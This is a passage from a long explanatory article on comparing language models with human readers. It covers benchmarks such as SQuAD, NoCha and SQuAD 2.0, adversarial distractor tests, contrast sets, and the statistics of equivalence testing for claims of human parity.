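Awadalla and colleagues found that the new Wikipedia test was again an exception, because every type of model scored almost the same on it as on SQuAD. The earlier result for text of the same kind therefore holds for a much wider range of models.

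The study provides less evidence about whether models match people on other text, because it did not test people. Many of its datasets also differ from SQuAD in their questions as well as their passages, so the source of the text cannot fully explain a drop in scores. When the prompt included worked examples, the researchers cut the test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save space. This must have removed some of the answers, especially in datasets with long passages, so the scores may underestimate the prompted models.

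Models have improved greatly since 2022, but the four tests from 2020 have become less useful for measuring the improvement. Anyone can download their questions and answers, so a recent model may have trained on them.

### New books and people who have read them

A model is less likely to have seen recently published novels, and people who have already read them for pleasure can serve as the human comparison. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build the NoCha benchmark, described in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. It covers 67 novels, 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. The books average about 98,500 words, several hundred times the length of a SQuAD paragraph.

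Readers of each book wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differ in a single respect. The NoCha website gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy novel. The true claim is that a character, Nusis, cannot work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens, despite her skills, and the false claim is that she can. To tell which is true, a reader has to know that the object is really the cure for a poison and opens no portal.

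The model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that called every claim true would score 0% despite getting half of them right. This rule is one reason some small models scored under 10%.

| Model (2024) | Pairs correct | On the 354 pairs that all six models judged |
|---|---|---|
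| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.0% |

The second column of scores compares the models more fairly, because some models could not fit the longer books and Google's models refused to process about half of the items.

Karpinska and colleagues report that people were 97.4% accurate, but this figure is not directly comparable with the models'. It means that a second group of readers agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 single claims. We can put GPT-4o on the same scale by being as generous as possible. If it got one claim right in every pair that it failed, its accuracy on single claims would be:

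$$55.8 + \frac{44.2}{2} = 77.9\%$$

That is still almost 20 points below the readers. The human sample was small, with one reader for each of six books, and people who choose to read a novel and then apply for paid work on it are probably attentive readers. Neither weakness is likely to explain a gap this large.

The models' errors suggest that they had more difficulty reasoning about a whole book than using one or two sentences from it. For a sample of 121 pairs, annotators judged how much of the book a reader would need. They found that 12.4% of the pairs depended on one or two sentences, while 47.9% required reasoning about the book as a whole. Models averaged 59.8% on the first group and 41.6% on the second. In another experiment, GPT-4o received the 50 excerpts that a search program ranked most relevant, which never made up more than 39% of a book. It scored 51.0% on the shared pairs,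 compared with 58.2% with the full text. GPT-4o apparently got most of its points from scattered passages, much as a SQuAD system does.

NoCha's human readers knew the whole book, whereas LongBench v2 gave its experts 15 minutes with documents they could not finish. But NoCha's advantage over older benchmarks shrinks as its books age. Its books from 2023 and 2024 are no longer new to models trained in 2026, which may have seen the text, reviews or plot summaries. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the claims private and have promised to add new books. Scores on those new books would be the most informative about current models.

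Developers can also train models for this type of test. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes a method for automatically generating true and false claims about books and training models on them. It uses NoCha as one of its tests and describes NoCha's human-written claims as much harder than its own, so a gain on NoCha would be a useful sign that the training transfers. But a model trained this way is no longer new to the test's format.

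The 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models, which handle long texts far better. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3, a 2025 model, scored 100% on questions about 128,000-token (roughly 96,000-word) stories from the website Fiction.live. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. According to the research group Epoch AI, the questions require readers to follow the order of events and infer what characters know, so the test involves more than finding a sentence.

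The test is small, however, with 36 questions about 30 stories. A model with a true error rate of 8% would answer all 36 correctly about one time in 20. The stories were also posted on a public website, where a developer's web crawler could have collected them. A perfect score shows that the test has become too easy to separate the best models, but without human answers to the same questions, it doesn't show how those models compare with people.

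Other tasks on novels remain harder for models. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on summarising plots, describing the story's world and working out how much time passes. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length at which o3 scored perfectly. The two results are compatible because answering a particular question about a story is a different task from keeping track of everything in it.

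Human scores vary with the task as much as models' scores do. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, wrote difficult questions about sets of long documents and found that individual people typically answered 40% to 60% correctly at the first attempt. At least one person answered each question correctly, and people who saw the correct answers usually agreed with them. A model that scored 70% on those questions would beat a typical individual, but 90% on NoCha's single claims would still be below the score of people who had read the books.

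## Altering the question or passage to see whether it is read

New passages show whether a system can handle unfamiliar text, but not how it finds its answers. To find out, researchers alter individual items from the same source so that a shortcut learned in training leads to the wrong answer. They might remove the question or the passage, insert a misleading sentence, ask something the passage doesn't answer, or change a word to reverse the meaning. If people still answer correctly and a system does not, its original score overstated how well it reads.

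### How far word matching can go

One shortcut is to look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Trischler and colleagues measured how well this works, using a rule that gives rarer words more weight. If a word *w* occurs in *n<sub>w</sub>* of *N* sentences, a standard weight is log(*N*/*n<sub>w</sub>*), and the score of a sentence *S* for a question *Q* is the sum over the words they share:

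$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{w \in S \cap Q} \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

One rule for finding the sentence that contains the answer gives no weight to words that occur in every sentence and a lot of weight to rare names. It ignores word order and isn't trained on the answers, yet it picked the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD's development questions, about as often as Stanford's own first system did.

On NewsQA, the same rule was right only 35.4% of the time. News articles are longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, so they contain more wrong sentences to choose from. To allow for this, Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into passages as long as news articles. The rule's accuracy fell but stayed well above its NewsQA score, so the questions, which NewsQA's workers wrote without seeing the article, must account for much of the difference.

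The rule finds only a sentence, and a system must still choose the right phrase within it. Even if a shortcut exists, a given system may not use it.

### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing systems on altered versions of five benchmarks. They made the question useless by pairing each passage with a random question. They made the passage useless by replacing it with random words and scattering possible answers among them, so that the system still had something to select. For "What causes precipitation to fall?", the passage would be random words with "gravity" and "within a cloud" mixed in.

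The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN: a name missing from a news summary | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What: a person missing from a news report | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test: a missing name | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test: a missing preposition | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
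| bAbI, task 3: computer-generated stories | 39 | 22 | 60 |

SQuAD did best of the five datasets, since systems scored poorly on it when given only the question or only the passage. With the passage alone, a system scored 14.8 points, presumably because the workers who wrote the questions tended to ask about certain kinds of phrase, such as names and dates. In the Children's Book Test, the system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a preposition, the system did slightly better without the story, so a high score on that task is not evidence that a system has read the story.

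Kaushik and Lipton did not test people, who could probably also guess many of the missing prepositions from one sentence. A high score on half an item therefore points to a flaw in the benchmark more than in any particular system. A claim of human parity on such a benchmark may be true, but it doesn't show that the system read the passage.

A low score with the question or passage removed does not rule out word matching, which needs both and so fails when either is missing. SQuAD's good result on this test is therefore compatible with the word-matching rule's score of 79.4%.

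The result also depends on the system. Kaushik and Lipton's SQuAD system, QANet, had learned little outside the benchmark and matched the answer key exactly on only 0.6% of questions without the passage. The small Llama model tested in 2026 answered 39.7% from memory. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because QANet had to pick its answer out of random words. But a benchmark that required reading in 2018 may no longer require it, so developers need to repeat the check for each new model.

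### Adding a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the question and passage intact and added one sentence to the end of the passage. The new sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. They produced it in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?":

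1. Change the question's meaning. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list of 26. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
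4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar independently, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five distractors for each question. In the main test, a program tries all of them on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In a milder test, it picks one at random.

One SQuAD question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage says that John Elway won that game at age 38. BiDAF, a leading system, answered correctly until researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It then answered "Jeff Dean". Unlike the sentence about Elway, the added sentence puts "quarterback" next to a name, but its number and game don't match those in the question.

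Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 development questions. For the human control, three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. All scores are F1.

| | Original passage | Random distractor | Worst distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet (ensemble), best on the original | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
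| Mnemonic Reader (single), best with distractors | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |

The random distractor gives the fairer comparison, because choosing the worst of five results lowers anyone's score. Suppose people answer 95% of items correctly and make their mistakes at random. The chance that they get five versions of an item right is:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Their score would fall by about 18 points even if no distractor ever misled them. With one random distractor, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost an average of 28.8.

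The errors support the same conclusion. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the systems had answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the system's new answer came from the added sentence. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their new mistakes had other causes. In a sample of 100 added sentences that had misled BiDAF, only one could be read as answering the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

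This is strong evidence against an ability claim for these sixteen systems, since people passed the test that the systems failed. It is no evidence against a test-set claim, and it is little evidence against a population claim because Wikipedia articles don't contain sentences like the one about the NBC division of Central Park. It is only indirect evidence about the systems that Microsoft and Alibaba announced in January 2018, which were not among the sixteen.

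A harsher version of the test used strings of ten words chosen to confuse a particular system, without regard to grammar. The average F1 score of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. People would presumably ignore the gibberish, but Jia and Liang could not test them because the method has to query its target too many times. The result shows that the systems were fragile, but without a human score, it can't be used to compare them with people.

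After the researchers added a distractor to every training passage, BiDAF's score on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained system scored 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 of a system trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual fake answers.

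### Asking questions that the passage does not answer

SQuAD 2.0 tests for a different weakness, answering even when the passage doesn't support an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. The workers could see the original SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones.

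The researchers then sorted 100 of the new questions by how they depart from the passage:

| Change | Share | What the passage says | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, number or date swapped | 21% | The Third Assessment Report projected a sea-level rise of 9–88 cm | What did the fourth report project? |
| Opposite word | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Whose extinction led to the rainforests' decline? |
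| Incompatible wording | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for some subscribers | What did BSkyB give away unconditionally? |
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | What have pharmacies never outsourced? |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, then returned | After which battle did they leave for good? |
| Other missing information | 24% | A variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | Who discovered *Y. pestis*? |
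| None: the passage does answer it | 7% | | |

When SQuAD 2.0 was released, the best system was a version of DocumentQA. It had scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, 5.4 points below people, but it scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, 23.2 points below the human score of 89.5. The gap may have grown a little because the new human score used a majority vote. The system's score on SQuAD 2.0 was also closer to the 48.9 that a program gets by always abstaining than to the human score.

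The systems failed despite training on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions. They were able to learn to abstain, however. When a program wrote the impossible questions by swapping names, numbers and opposites, the same system scored 89.6, against 67.6 on the development questions that people had written. A researcher who had used only the automatic questions would have concluded that the system could recognize unanswerable questions.

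People gave far fewer wrong answers to unanswerable questions than the systems did, but for both, about half of those wrong answers exactly matched the tempting phrase.

At release, then, the test was good evidence that these systems did not read as well as people. By March 2019 another system had passed the human score, so the objection in that form no longer applied to the best systems. But the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so a system could have learned how crowdworkers make a question impossible, for example by adding "never", without checking the passage. The labelling errors also limit the score an accurate reader can reach, because 7% of the questions marked unanswerable do have answers. If the test set has the same rate, a reader who finds those answers would be marked wrong on about 300 of its 8,862 questions.

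### Small edits that change the answer

A more precise test changes as little as possible. In the passage about American football, Josh Norman made four interceptions and Kurt Coleman made seven. Changing "seven" to "three" makes Norman the player with the most. A system that answers "Norman" because the name appears near the right words gets the edited item right and the original wrong. Only a system that compares the numbers gets both right, so a system must answer both versions correctly to get credit.

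Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed such tests in 2020 under the name *contrast sets*. They argued that a benchmark's creators should edit some of its test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the answer. They did this for ten language benchmarks, including DROP, and models' scores fell by up to 25%. Hand editing keeps the passages natural, but it needs experts and produces small tests.

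*Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2024) studies a cheaper method, in which a program generates football reports from templates and then edits them. For example, "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" becomes "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away", so the sentence no longer reports a goal.

A system trained on Wikipedia questions might fail because it has never met a football report, not because it misreads "almost". Schlegel and colleagues therefore count only the items that the system answers correctly before the edit:

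$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{items right both before and after the edit}}{\text{items right before the edit}}$$

If a system gets 80 of 100 original items right and 9 of those 80 are still right after the edit, it scores about 11%. That is what RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored after training on SQuAD:

| Training data | F1 on SQuAD | Consistency on edited reports |
|---|---|---|
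| SQuAD | 90.4 | 11% |
| SQuAD and 1,000 unedited reports | 90.6 | 9% |
| SQuAD and 1,000 edited reports | 90.6 | 92% |
| SQuAD and 500 of each | 90.6 | 87% |

Training on unedited football reports did not help, so unfamiliarity with the subject was not the problem. Training on a thousand edited examples seemed to fix the problem almost completely, without changing the SQuAD score.

The researchers then moved "almost" to a harmless position, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away." The goal counts again, so the answer should match the original. A model trained on both kinds of report had 94% consistency on edits with words like "almost", but it answered only 0.03% of the harmless versions correctly because it had learned to disregard any sentence containing such a word.

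Schlegel and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind can show that a system lacks an ability but not that it has one. They advise against training on similar items before the test, because a system will probably learn the pattern of the edits. BiDAF's recovery after training on distractors may likewise mean only that it learned the pattern of the distractors.

People were not tested on the reports. A fluent reader would surely notice "almost" in a single sentence, but a generated report might confuse people in other ways. The model that did best on the edited items got only 64% of the unedited ones right. The 11% is good evidence that RoBERTa missed the effect of the word, but without a human score it does not show how far the model trailed people on these items. Jia and Liang's distractors are better evidence for comparing models with people, because people answered the altered items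 too.

### When an old failure stops being evidence

Samuel Bowman, who had measured human performance on GLUE with Nikita Nangia, warned in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021) against citing the failures of old systems as if they described current ones. One of his examples is Jia and Liang's study, which researchers kept citing as evidence of weakness after much better systems had appeared. Bowman argues that understating what systems can do is also harmful, because it makes it harder to prevent damage from the systems in use and to prepare for more capable ones.

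Such evidence can quickly go out of date, as SQuAD 2.0 shows. The 23.2-point gap between humans and the best model in 2018 closed within a year, and by 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed hardly any of the questions that Vendrow and colleagues had cleaned. The model's 2018 score of 66.3 is therefore no longer evidence of a limit of AI.

A more recent case is SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from nine people without specialist knowledge. Its creators used to say on the website that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since struck out that sentence and the words "Still Surpasses" in the heading. The claim was already weak before they struck it out, because a lead of 1.8 points is about four questions and nine people are a small sample.

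The old experiments are still useful despite Bowman's warning. Sixteen systems with respectable SQuAD scores failed when the passage contained a distractor, and RoBERTa scored 90.4 on SQuAD while missing the word "almost". A high SQuAD score is therefore compatible with serious misreading, and this remains true of the benchmark even as models improve. But we cannot tell from these experiments whether a model released in 2026 misreads in the same way.

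To find out, researchers have to run the test again. Jia and Liang published their programs, so anyone can generate new distractors for a new model. Reusing the original ones is risky because they have been public since 2017. The experiment with BiDAF suggests varying the fake answers and the position of the added sentence.

### Humanity's First Exam

Current models still make some mistakes on items that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured how often they do. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions of one task. In one example, a model sees a picture of a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

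The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given repeated attempts, they solved every family of four versions at least once. But when a family counted only if the model got all four versions right on every attempt, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic. With four tries at each of four versions, a model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass this share of families:

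$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

The best models scored much higher than 61%, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, and they are very reliable on the rest.

Most of the failures involve images. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam has 316 questions with images and 228 with text alone. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. Text questions make up 42% of the exam but at most 27% of the wrong answers, so models failed a text question at most about half as often as an image question. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped far more on text than on images.

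The average of 85.8% is therefore a poor measure of how reliably these models read. A claim about reading should be based only on the text questions, though many of those test something else, such as simple arithmetic or following a formatting rule.

Kelly and colleagues kept an easy question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had failed it at least once in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes models look less reliable than they would be on easy questions in general.

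The researchers selected tasks that people can solve with common sense or perception, but people sometimes make mistakes on tasks they can solve. A person who made a random mistake on 1% of answers would give 16 correct answers in a row about 85% of the time, almost exactly the average of the five best models. To say that people are more reliable than the models, we would need to give people the same four versions the same number of times and count a family only when every answer was right.

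## Designing a human comparison that can support a claim

Most faults in a human baseline cannot be repaired afterwards. If the readers were rushed, or answered different questions from the model, later analysis cannot recover the score they would otherwise have got, so whoever runs or commissions a comparison has to make the main decisions before anyone answers a question. Suppose a developer wants to say that its model answers questions about everyday English prose as well as adults do.

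### The claim and the people it names

For a test-set claim, almost any test is acceptable if the announcement describes it accurately. For a population claim, the developer must specify the texts and the people precisely enough for someone else to sample from both. For example, "adults" is too vague, but a recruiter could find "adults in Britain who finished secondary school and read English every day". If the model will take over work from insurance clerks, it should be compared with insurance clerks.

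Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to choose the readers' level of expertise deliberately and to leave the research team out of the sample, because team members may have their own ideas about how to do the task. This rule would exclude the three researchers who scored 95.1 F1 on SQuAD.

The developer should also write down how small a difference will count as equal, which readers the analysis will exclude, and how it will combine the remaining readers' answers. Someone outside the company should hold a dated copy. Otherwise the developer can try several analyses and publish the most flattering one.

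### The passages and the answer key

The passages should come from several sources, since the rebuilt SQuAD tests showed that systems can match people on one kind of text and trail them on another. In this example the sources might be newspaper articles, forum posts, product reviews and public information leaflets. The developer lists everything each source published after the model's training data ends and draws passages from the list at random. Writers who did not produce any of the model's training questions then write a few questions about each passage. The questions stay private until every model and reader has answered them.

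At least three people who are not among the readers being tested should independently answer each question to supply the reference answers. The model and the readers can then be scored against the same reference answers, which removes the advantage systems had on SQuAD of an extra reference answer to match. Graders who decide whether a differently worded answer is acceptable should not know whether a person or a model wrote it.

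A small pilot will show whether outsiders agree with the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 30 items from each of nine published benchmarks to 117 new participants, whose answers matched the key only 69.7% of the time on average. One item asked how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is. The keyed answer was "unsupportive", but the participants' average rating was 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. Most of these benchmarks test matters of judgement, such as irony and morals, so agreement should be higher on a reading test. If it is not, the developer should fix the questions before paying for the full study.

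### Giving people and the model the same test

The human readers and the model should get the same passages, questions and instructions. If the model's prompt contains five worked examples, the readers should see the same five. If the readers can search the web, the model should be able to as well. Each reader should get the questions in a different random order, so that tiredness does not always affect the same questions.

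Practice is harder to match. Cowley and colleagues recommend testing people who are new to the task, while Declerck and colleagues recommend training people thoroughly, to match the effort that goes into improving systems. The right choice depends on the claim. Newcomers are suitable for a claim about people doing the task for the first time, but for a claim about people who do it regularly, readers should practise on separate questions, with feedback, until their scores stop rising. A model fine-tuned on 80,000 similar questions will still have had far more practice than any reader, and the developer should say so.

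Pay should reflect how long careful work takes, which the pilot can measure. Cowley and colleagues set their rate this way, at about $15 an hour, in a study of how people learn to recognise unfamiliar objects. About a tenth of their trials were easy items or attention checks, which let them remove people who were not trying. Removing people for low scores on ordinary questions, however, changes the population that the baseline represents.

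Readers who work unsupervised at home can now paste a passage into a chatbot, which would turn the study into a comparison between two models. The developer needs to supervise the sessions or find some other way to detect chatbot use.

The developer should keep every individual answer, the time it took, and codes identifying the reader, passage and source. Declerck and colleagues point out that these records let others recalculate the human score with a different measure, or compare the best and worst annotators. They are also needed for the paired analysis that nobody outside Stanford could do on SQuAD's hidden test.

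### Average, best or majority vote

Suppose three readers score 88, 91 and 94, and a majority vote of the three scores 95. The model scores 92.

| Human score | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the individuals | 91 | Does the model do as well as a typical reader from this group? |
| Best individual | 94 | Does it do as well as the strongest reader available? |
| Majority vote | 95 | Does it do as well as a panel that pools its answers? |

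The model beats the average reader but not the best reader or the panel. All three comparisons could be useful. A company deciding whether to give a clerk's work to a model needs the comparison with the average reader, while a hospital where three specialists vote on each case needs the comparison with the panel. A developer who claims that a model has surpassed all human readers needs to compare it with the best reader, after searching hard for that person.

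The best individual score is the easiest to misread because it partly reflects luck. If 20 readers who would each get 90% right in the long run answered 200 questions each, the highest score would average about 94% through chance alone. To find out how good the top scorer is, researchers have to retest that person on new questions.

For a claim about "people", the average is usually the right choice. If the developer has kept the individual answers, it can also report the other two without collecting more.

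### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two sides were equally good. When the data would not be surprising, researchers often report that there was no difference. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science, because the same result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one.

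If a non-significant difference counts as parity, testing fewer questions makes parity easier to claim. Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 questions, the size of several human samples in SuperGLUE. Only the person is right on 10 questions, and only the model is right on 5. The model trails by 5 points with a standard error of about 3.9, so the difference is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 11.4 points behind to 1.4 points ahead. If the true gap were 5 points, a study of this size would find no significant difference about three times in four.

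An equivalence test removes that incentive by making the developer show that the difference is small. The developer first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. A margin of 2 points treats up to 20 extra wrong answers in every 1,000 as unimportant, which may be reasonable for product reviews but unacceptable for drug labels.

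The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is 2 or more points worse than people and the other to rule out that it is 2 or more points better. Both succeed, at a 5% error rate, exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

The number of questions needed depends on how often exactly one side is right. Call that share *d* and the margin *m*. If the true difference is zero, the number of independent questions is:

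$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2\,d}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2 \times 0.15}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}060$$

Here *α* is the 5% risk of declaring equivalence when the true gap is as large as the margin. The study's power, 1 − *β*, is the 90% chance of declaring equivalence when the model and humans are truly equal. The formula halves *β* because the study can fail in two ways, by making the model look too good or too bad. The *z* values come from the normal distribution, 95% of which lies below 1.645 standard errors above the mean.

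With 4,060 questions and *d* at 15%, exactly one side is right on 609 questions. Suppose the model alone is right on 315 of these and the person alone on 294. The model then leads by 21 questions, or 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 points, which is inside the margin, so the developer can claim equivalence. The developer could still claim it if either side led by as many as 40 questions.

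Small changes in a study's aim can greatly change how large the study must be. Every row below is for 90% power and assumes that on 15% of questions, exactly one side is right.

| What the developer wants to show | Assumed true difference | Independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model is less than 2 points worse than people | 0 | 3,210 |
| The two are within 2 points of each other | 0 | 4,060 |
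| The two are within 2 points of each other | 1 point | 12,850 |
| The two are within 1 point of each other | 0 | 16,230 |
| The model is better than people | 2 points | 3,940 |

The first row is a non-inferiority test, which needs only one of the two one-sided tests. It suits the usual meaning of human parity, which allows the model to be better than humans. The formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) would also give 3,210 questions for the two-sided claim. With that many questions, the two-sided test would succeed only 80% of the time when the model and humans perform equally well, because the formula does not halve *β*.

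A difference can also be both statistically significant and within the margin. With 16,000 questions, a lead of 1 point would have a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the model would be better than people, but by an amount the developer had already declared too small to matter.

Equivalence in this sense concerns only the average. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their average scores differed by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other was wrong. A model and a group of people could likewise get equal scores but make quite different mistakes. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which also resemble people in their errors and doubts. An equivalence test on scores can support only the claim that a system is human-level.

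### What passages and readers add

The figure of 4,060 assumes independent questions. To allow for clustering by passage, researchers multiply it by 1 + (*c* − 1)*ρ*, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (2015) explains for equivalence studies. Here *c* is the number of questions per passage and *ρ*, as before, is the correlation between their results. If *ρ* is 0.05, five questions per passage raise the requirement by a fifth, to about 4,870, and 207 questions per article, as in SQuAD's test set, raise it to about 45,900. It is therefore much better to spread the questions over many passages.

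In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) found that allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores 1.10 times as large on RACE's high-school questions and 3.05 times as large on DROP. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so 4,060 questions would become about 4,900 at the RACE ratio or 38,000 at the DROP ratio. These ratios are for single models' scores. The increase should usually be smaller in a paired comparison, because a passage that is hard for both sides affects the difference between them less.

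Readers vary too, and more questions cannot remove that uncertainty. If a study tests three people, its human score depends on which three it happened to recruit. Let *s* be the standard deviation of accuracy among readers in the population and *k* the number of readers, each answering a separate share of the questions. The standard error of the difference is then roughly:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d\,[1+(c-1)\rho]}{n} + \frac{s^2}{k}}$$

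For the 2-point margin and 90% power, the standard error must be no more than 0.61 points. Suppose readers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10 readers, the variation between readers alone contributes 0.95 points, so the study would be unlikely to succeed however many questions it used. A design with 49 readers and about 9,740 questions, five per passage, would work. Each reader would answer about 200 questions.

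The value of *s* has to come from a pilot, and small samples can mislead here too. The four annotators who set the human score on WiC, SuperGLUE's word-meaning task, scored between 79% and 82%, but each answered only 100 items. The standard error of each score was therefore about 4 points, so the narrow range is weak evidence of how much their abilities differed.

### What published guidance asks for

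Declerck et al. and Cowley et al. wrote for researchers who run human studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for what AI developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Its items on human baselines apply equally well to reading tests. Each item has a minimum requirement and a fuller version that earns full credit.

| | Declerck and colleagues | Cowley and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues |
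|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | State number, background, recruitment and pay | State number, expertise and recruitment | State number and qualifications; recruitment for full credit |
| Preparation | Train and motivate them well | Run a pilot; use people new to the task | State time allowed and resources; motivation for full credit |
| Items | Criticise the use of different test sets | Match them as closely as possible | Disclose important differences for full credit |
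| Uncertainty | Publish individual answers | Report variation among people | Report it for full credit |

McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues, both for its advice to set the number of participants by a power calculation and for its warning that shortening or modifying a test for people can make the scores less comparable. If a developer has no human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues ask it to explain why and to offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

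The guidance is consistent on most of the basics. For parity claims, its main gap is that no item on human performance requires an equivalence margin. A developer could meet all of these items and still announce parity because a small study found no significant difference. McCaslin and colleagues come closest to requiring a margin elsewhere in their standard, where they ask developers to state what results would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance.

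### What studies and developers disclose

Cowley and colleagues looked at the papers behind the human scores on SuperGLUE and related benchmarks. Some papers left out how many people were tested, how they were recruited, how much their scores varied, or exactly what they had to do. A well-known claim of better-than-human image classification was based on one annotator's performance.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which did not yet exist when the developers wrote them. All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory work. Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human score, which OpenAI and Anthropic both included. None of the developers stated concretely what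 results would have overturned their conclusions.

Reed and colleagues then added published human scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of experts on three tests and "plausibly within the margin of error" on three others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. So even a careful attempt to supply a missing baseline can produce an unequal comparison, because the available human scores are often for a different test.

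Singh's audit covers a narrower kind of claim, that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims had a numerical margin stated in advance or item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on. Five had too little information for any numerical check. Claims of human-level performance may be better documented, but comparing a model with its own compressed copy is much easier than comparing it with people, and developers still did not define equivalence in advance.

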